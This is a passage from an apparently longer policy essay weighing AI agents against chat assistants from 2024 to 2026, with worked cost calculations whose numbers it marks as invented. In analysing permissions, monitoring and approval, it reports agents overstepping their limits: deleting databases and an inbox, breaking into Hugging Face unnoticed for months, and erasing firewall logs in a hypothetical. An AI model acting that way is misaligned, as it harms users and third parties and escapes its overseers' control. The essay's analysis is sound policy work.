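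### Knowledge and use at three dates

At the end of 2024, very few people depended on agents. Anthropic had released a test version of a feature that let Claude operate a computer in October, and Mitchell and colleagues write that in the last months of the year, companies began marketing agents as the next big advance. OpenAI reported in December that 300 million people used ChatGPT every week. The evidence on agents consisted mainly of arguments from their design. AgentHarm had shown that many agents would carry out harmful requests, but its main results did not compare them with chatbots. A company that chose assistants over agents then would have relied almost entirely on reasoning rather than measurements.

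Agents spread quickly in 2025. OpenAI released Operator in January and ChatGPT Agent in July. Anthropic opened Claude Code to all customers in May, and announced in December that Claude Code's revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year. In the McKinsey survey, 62% of companies were at least experimenting with agents and 23% were expanding their use somewhere in the business, but no more than 10% were doing so in any one function, such as marketing. Staufer and colleagues found that more than twice as many papers mentioned AI agents in 2025 as in the previous five years combined.

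By the end of 2025, people also had some direct evidence. Chiang and colleagues had compared one model as a chatbot and as an agent on ten harmful requests. Replit's agent had deleted a company's database, and Anthropic had described two campaigns in which attackers used Claude Code. The evidence about assistants had also grown, and now included several lawsuits over deaths and OpenAI's estimates of how many users showed signs of distress.

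In December 2026, agents were in ordinary use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says they had "entered the mainstream". According to Anthropic, Claude Code's annualized revenue had already passed $2.5 billion in February. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, reported in July that revenue from the most advanced models had grown by over 400% in a year, and that OpenClaw and its offshoots had become the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. The 400% figure includes revenue from assistants, so it doesn't show how much of the growth came from agents.

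| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of agents | Test versions and early products | Many companies experimenting, a few large products | Ordinary use, including in critical infrastructure |
| Evidence on agents | Arguments from design, and tests of refusal | A small matched comparison, a few serious incidents and attacks | Larger matched comparisons, tests of overstepping and supervision, hundreds of incident records |
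| Evidence on assistants | Some reported deaths, early trials on learning and medical advice | Lawsuits, OpenAI's estimates of distress, more trials | Larger trials on loneliness and persuasion |
| Comparable rates of harm for both designs | None | None | None |

The last row matters most for a general choice between the two designs. Researchers learned a lot in two years about how agents fail, but they still couldn't say which design did more harm for the same work.

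### What developers didn't disclose

Some of this ignorance was avoidable. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of public safety information, such as test results, known incidents and protections against misuse, for each of the 30 agents in their index. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. The gaps tended to be largest for the products that worked with the least supervision: 66% of entries were empty for agents that businesses build into their own work, 60% for agents that operate a web browser, and 44% for chat products.

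Companies had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks. A report on the model alone is a poor substitute, because the harness can change how often a model refuses a harmful request or oversteps its instructions. Companies had published scores on tests of ability for more agents, nine of the 30, but often without matching safety results.

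A blank entry doesn't prove that a company did no testing, because Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The index also stops at 31 December 2025, so it can't show whether disclosure improved in 2026.

Collingridge's information problem concerns effects that nobody can know early on. But each company already knew whether it had tested its agent and what it had found. A rule requiring developers to publish this information could have reduced ignorance in 2025 without waiting for agents to spread.

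### Whether the knowledge came in time

*Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests considering what people know about a technology separately from how well they can control it. This distinction is useful for agents because some changes stayed easy to make from 2024 to 2026, while others became harder.

A company can still make an agent ask before it deletes anything, or remove its access to email, by changing the harness. It doesn't need a new model or data centre, because assistants and agents use the same ones. A few companies could also change much of the market, since almost all the agents in the index relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Companies therefore learned that broad permissions and unchecked deletions are dangerous early enough to act on it cheaply.

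Going back to assistants altogether has become harder. A business that has reorganised its work around agents would have to hire or retrain people, some of whom may be out of practice. Companies that sell agents would lose revenue, and could lose customers to competitors that kept selling them. No one can recall open-source agents such as OpenClaw from the computers that already run them. A general return to assistants would clearly have cost less at the end of 2024, when there was little to undo, though no one has measured what it would cost now.

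Changing the law takes longer than changing a setting. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and brought it into force in August 2024, before agents were in wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has since delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Many agents may not count as high-risk, because the category depends largely on the use a company intends for its product, and a general-purpose agent has no single intended use. A government that waited for the evidence of 2026 before starting to write a similar law might not have it in effect before 2030.

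The evidence thus came in time for specific protections but not for a general choice. This outcome is less severe than Collingridge's dilemma suggests, but only if companies use the protections while they are still easy to adopt.

### Prefer mistakes that are cheap to correct

Collingridge thought people should choose options that they could correct if they turned out to be wrong. He didn't think people should wait until they could predict a technology's effects, or stop every technology whose effects they couldn't predict. Genus and Stirling describe several parts of this advice that people often leave out when they cite Collingridge's dilemma.

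One approach is to compare options by what it would cost to correct a mistake, which Collingridge called the control cost. When nobody knows that cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less if they abandon them. He also preferred technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can find and fix a mistake quickly and end up not much worse off than if they had chosen correctly. Finally, he wanted people to keep several options in use so that they never depend on just one.

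Anthropic's vending machine experiment, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, is an example of a cheap mistake. In 2025, the company had Claude run a small shop in its office, where it sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to anyone who asked. A later version did much better there, but when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The trial cost little, anyone could have ended it by unplugging the machine, and it showed that good results in one office didn't carry over to another. Anthropic would have learned the same thing at much greater expense if it had put the first version in charge of its purchasing.

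Detecting a mistake can take longer than correcting it. OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew they had broken into Hugging Face, but it discovered the attack about two months after one of its teams first saw the agents' unauthorised messages. By Collingridge's standard, an agent that can be stopped but isn't effectively monitored is still an inflexible technology, because nobody knows when to stop it.

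Collingridge also described how a precaution can make people more dependent on a technology. Energy planners who feared shortages built extra power stations. Consumers then used the extra power, which seemed to prove that the planners had been right to expect high demand. Agents could create a similar dependence. A company that expects more customer enquiries than its staff can answer might bring in agents, then make enquiries so easy to send that only agents could handle them all.

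This advice seems to favour assistants, because a business can hand over more work later if it keeps people involved, but can't easily bring them back once it has let them go. But people come to depend on assistants too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it brought the older model back for paying customers within days. An agent that tidies files once a month may be easier to give up than a chatbot someone talks to every night.

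One limit of this advice is that small, flexible systems often lose the savings that come with scale. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could influence it. This matters for agents because an agent may harm someone who didn't choose to use it. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI ran its test.

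### A decision rule with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how the cost of changing later affects the choice. It compares favouring assistants now with waiting for better evidence and switching to assistants only if agents prove much worse. It uses four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that agents will prove much worse than assistants.
- *C* is the benefit people lose if they favour assistants and it turns out that they didn't need to.
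- *D* is the damage agents do while people wait, if agents are much worse.
- *K* is the cost of changing to assistants later.

Acting now is a mistake only if agents are not much worse, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. Waiting is a mistake only if they are much worse, so its expected loss is *p*(*D* + *K*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 0.4, *C* is 20 and *D* is 10, where *C* and *D* are in billions of dollars or any other unit that measures harm and benefit on one scale.

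| Cost of changing later | Acting now | Waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K* = 15 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 | 0.4 × (10 + 15) = 10 | Waiting |
| *K* = 90 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 | 0.4 × (10 + 90) = 40 | Acting now |

Agents are more likely than not to be fine in both rows, but favouring assistants is much better in the second. The two choices are equally good when *K* is 20.

Under the same rule, acting is justified when *p*, the chance of serious trouble, is above *C*/(*C* + *D* + *K*). That threshold is 44% when *K* is 15 and 17% when *K* is 90. People who disagree about how dangerous agents are may therefore still agree about what to do, if they all think a later change would be very expensive.

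Each quantity is harder to estimate than it appears in the rule. *C* depends on how long a restriction lasts. A company that holds back an agent for three months loses far less than a country whose law takes five years to repeal. If assistants are the riskier design, *C* must also include the extra harm they do. And a single value of *K* doesn't distinguish changing a setting from rebuilding a business.

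### Waiting for evidence that may not come

The rule assumes that people who wait will eventually learn whether agents are worse. If they won't, waiting just means carrying on with agents.

Suppose there is only an even chance that the evidence will arrive. If it doesn't, and agents are much worse, people keep using them and suffer a further loss of 60. With *K* at 15, the expected loss from waiting rises from 10 to 0.4 × (10 + 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 60) = 19. Acting now seems the better choice, since its loss is 12.

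But the same lack of evidence also raises the expected loss from acting. People who favoured assistants needlessly would never find out, and would go on losing the benefits of agents. If that raised *C* from 20 to 40, the expected loss from acting would be 0.6 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 40) = 18. The two choices would then have almost the same expected loss, so a lack of evidence doesn't by itself favour either one. It mainly makes gathering evidence more valuable.

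After 2024 to 2026, there is reason to doubt that the evidence would accumulate without deliberate study. Agents came into wide use, but incident records still could not be used to calculate how often they caused harm. Models also changed every few months, so finding out whether agents in general are riskier than assistants would require repeated comparisons of the two using current models.

Holding agents back could also prevent people from learning about them. Supervised trials avoid this problem, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal form for them. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The authority can suspend a test if it finds a serious risk to health, safety or rights. Eguiluz and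 colleagues see this as a way to act early while keeping rules flexible. Sandboxes would be most useful for choosing between agents and assistants if companies had to test both on the same tasks, which the Act does not require.

### The case for favouring assistants early

Mitchell and colleagues oppose building fully autonomous agents, and Bengio, in his 2025 work on superintelligent agents, proposes developing systems without goals instead. Their positions are not quite a general preference for chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues accept agents that leave people some control, and Bengio's proposed Scientist AI was a research plan that no company could have offered in place of an agent. (The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio leads, doesn't recommend policies, so it can't be counted as support for either position.)

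Their case was strongest in early 2025. Agents were so unreliable that people would have lost little by going without them for a year or two, and hardly any businesses depended on them. Customers could still have used the same models as assistants, keeping much of their value for writing, research and programming. Mitchell and colleagues said they found "no clear benefit" of full autonomy, but many foreseeable harms. If there was also some chance of an irreversible catastrophe, *D* or *K* was enormous, and even a small *p* would justify restraint.

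Some of what happened later supports them. Agents did overstep their instructions, and assistants could not have carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

The benefits of agents also grew much faster than their unreliability in 2024 suggested they would. By early 2026, customers were paying for Claude Code at a rate of billions of dollars a year. This is some evidence that they valued it, though buyers can overestimate what a product does for them. By then *C* was no longer small. Defenders of full autonomy expect much larger future benefits from it, such as help with climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over even the most capable systems.

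Favoring assistants over agents would also have left the harms of assistants in place, and might have increased them by giving people more reason to spend time with chatbots. One company could not have made the choice for the others, and criminals could still have built agents from downloaded models. These objections are weaker against a government's choice, because a government can restrict every seller in its territory.

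If *D* can be as large as the worst catastrophe anyone imagines, the rule would favour stopping almost any new technology. Bengio argues that capable systems with goals are especially dangerous, which would separate them from most inventions. But the argument concerns systems at least as capable as people, so it gives less reason to hold back an agent that sorts email.

### The case for limiting what agents can do

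In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and to give each agent the least access it needs. Organisations should then expand an agent's freedom gradually if it performs well, and reduce it if it performs badly.

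The agencies also want a person to approve actions that would do a lot of damage or be hard to reverse, such as deleting important records. They say the people who design or run the system must decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, it could misjudge an action as harmless and take it without asking.

One of their examples shows why permissions matter. An organisation gives an agent access to all its files so that it can install security updates. An employee who wants to hide something asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic in and out of the network. The agent does both because nothing prevents it from deleting the logs, which the employee could not have done alone. Reading the request more carefully might have helped, but an agent that could only install updates would have been safe even if it misread the request.

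This position requires the least knowledge of the three, because an agent that can delete logs is more dangerous than one that can't, whether or not agents are worse than assistants in general. The agencies acknowledge that methods for testing the security of agents are still immature. In advice very close to Collingridge's, they write that until these methods improve, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

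Their approach also fits the recorded incidents. The agents that emptied Summer Yue's inbox and deleted databases belonging to a Replit customer and PocketOS all had the permissions needed to do so. Narrower permissions would have prevented the damage however the model behaved.

Human approval is the weaker part because people often approve actions that nobody requested, as Yan's experiment showed. The agencies partly avoid this problem by reserving approval for the most serious actions, which leaves people fewer requests to judge. But no experiment has yet shown how much harm the agencies' full set of recommendations prevents.

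The agencies' advice is also stricter than it first appears. Organisations that used agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would have to leave much of their programming, finance and customer service to people and assistants. The agencies even suggest that organisations consider whether they could drop a repetitive task before they automate it. The advice is voluntary, and it came when agents were already in use in critical infrastructure and defence, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges.

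### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that anyone can usefully estimate *p* for the worst outcomes. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) argues that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are not meaningful because there are no past cases to check them against. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* proposes that governments concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm of any kind. They would do this through measures such as better security for computer networks, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

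If nobody can predict which design will do more harm, it is better to work on measures that protect against both than to favor one. A hospital with good backups can recover its records whether an agent deleted them, a criminal encrypted them or a doctor lost them by following a chatbot's bad advice. Such measures also help against people who ignore the rules. A ban on selling agents wouldn't stop an extortionist who runs one on a private computer, but patched software and backups might protect the victim. Relying on these measures also avoids the risk that a government entrenches the wrong design.

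By 2026, some people who worry more about catastrophe supported the argument. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues made societal resilience a fourth main area of safety research, alongside assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them, because they said the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough.

However, they also wrote that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. Recovering from a deleted database is much harder than withholding permission to delete it, and the burden often falls on somebody other than the agent's owner. Some harm can't be undone, such as a leak of medical records or a person's death after talking to a chatbot. Resilience is a good reason not to depend entirely on choosing the right design, but the choice still matters.

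### How much evidence a policy needs

These positions reflect a disagreement about how much evidence governments should have before they act. In a 2024 essay, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that the risks used to justify a "highly committal policy" should meet a "high evidentiary standard". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied that too high a standard can prevent people from ever getting the evidence.

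Casper and colleagues argue partly that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what is easy to measure. After users reported threatening messages from Bing Chat in 2023, Microsoft fixed the product but never published an account of what had gone wrong. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's long insistence that the science was unsettled. They also point out that five of the essay's authors had ties to AI or technology companies that it didn't list. Those ties are a reason to read the essay carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

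Casper and colleagues' main contribution is to separate two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by forbidding agents to make payments. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them publish test results. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, which produces the missing evidence and is usually much less burdensome if it proves unnecessary.

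Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind, including outside risk assessments, monitoring after release and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety. Critics might object that such rules create paperwork and make stricter ones more likely. They answer that large developers had already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded people they were needed.

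Many of their measures apply to developers of the most advanced AI systems, which could leave out companies that build agents on somebody else's model. Many companies in the index do this, including most of the business platforms, the group with the largest gaps in safety information. If a rule covered only the companies that train models, the public would learn little about those agents.

The EU's AI Act, which the EU largely designed before agents were common, gives some support to Bommasani and colleagues' caution. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits agents poorly because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that each company's role is clear. A law that favoured assistants in 2024 could have suited later systems just as poorly, for instance by defining an assistant as a system without tools when most chatbots were about to gain web search.

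The two sides moved closer in 2025. In July, Bommasani and colleagues published a new version of their argument in *Science*. They wrote that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, for instance through testing before release and legal protection for outside researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on which Bommasani also worked, counts theoretical predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. It also stresses that the chance to shape a technology may not last long.

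People still disagree about how far prediction alone can justify a burdensome rule. Under the broader definition of evidence, a government in 2024 had some reason to worry about agents, because the arguments about irreversible actions and wide access were sound. Later incidents confirmed them. But those arguments couldn't show that agents would do more harm than assistants overall, because they included no measure of how often people catch an assistant's mistakes or how much harm conversations do.

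### Smaller choices than assistant or agent

People had many options between favouring assistants everywhere and doing nothing. These narrower choices needed less evidence and were easier to reverse. The table gives a rough judgement of when people knew enough to make each one.

| Choice | What people needed to know | When they knew it | Cost of reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require developers to publish tests of the whole agent | That outsiders couldn't see the results | End of 2024 | Low |
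| Make asking before risky actions the default | That agents make mistakes and some can't be undone | End of 2024 | Low: users can change a setting |
| Fund research on safer designs and direct comparisons | That the answer was unknown and mattered | End of 2024 | Low: the money is spent, but nobody loses a product |
| Keep agents out of particular high-stakes tasks | How agents and people perform on those tasks | Varies by task | Moderate |
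| Favour assistants for most work | That agents do more harm for the same work, by enough to outweigh their benefits | Not by December 2026 | High, and rising as agents improve |

Under the decision rule, a narrower choice can be better than either favouring assistants or waiting. Take the case in which *K*, the loss from changing later, is 90, and suppose agents had to ask before taking irreversible actions. If this requirement proved needless, it would lose 3 units of benefit. If agents were much worse, it would cut the damage while waiting from 10 to 4, and it would cut *K* from 90 to 15 because businesses would keep people who understand the work. Its expected loss would be 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (4 + 15) = 9.4, compared with 12 for favouring assistants and 40 for waiting. These numbers are also invented, and the result depends on the requirement keeping *K* low. If people approved every request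 without reading it and forgot how to do the work, *K* would stay near 90 and the expected loss would be about 39.4, almost the same as for waiting.

Another advantage of a default is that it leaves the choice to people who know their own work. A programmer with good backups can turn off the approval requests, while somebody trying an agent for the first time keeps them. But a default protects people only while they keep it, and experienced users of Claude Code often let it run without approvals. HubSpot, which sells business software, requires approval by default in the agents its customers build, but customers can also set up agents that start automatically and run without approval.

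Funding research restricts nobody, so it needs the least evidence of harm. In 2025, a government could have paid for a trial that gave some people an agent and others an assistant for the same work, and repeated it with each new generation of models. The trial would have cost very little compared with a mistaken ban or a serious accident. It would also have directly measured the difference in risk between agents and assistants, which neither wider use nor incident records showed.

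The case for limiting irreversible actions depends least on which design is riskier, because the limits protect users of both. If an email service keeps deleted messages for 30 days, a user can recover an airline booking confirmation whether an agent deleted it or the user deleted it on an assistant's advice. A bank that delays large payments to new recipients gives the customer time to notice a fraud, whether the customer or an agent made the payment. These protections would have been worth having in 2024 even if agents had turned out to be perfectly safe.
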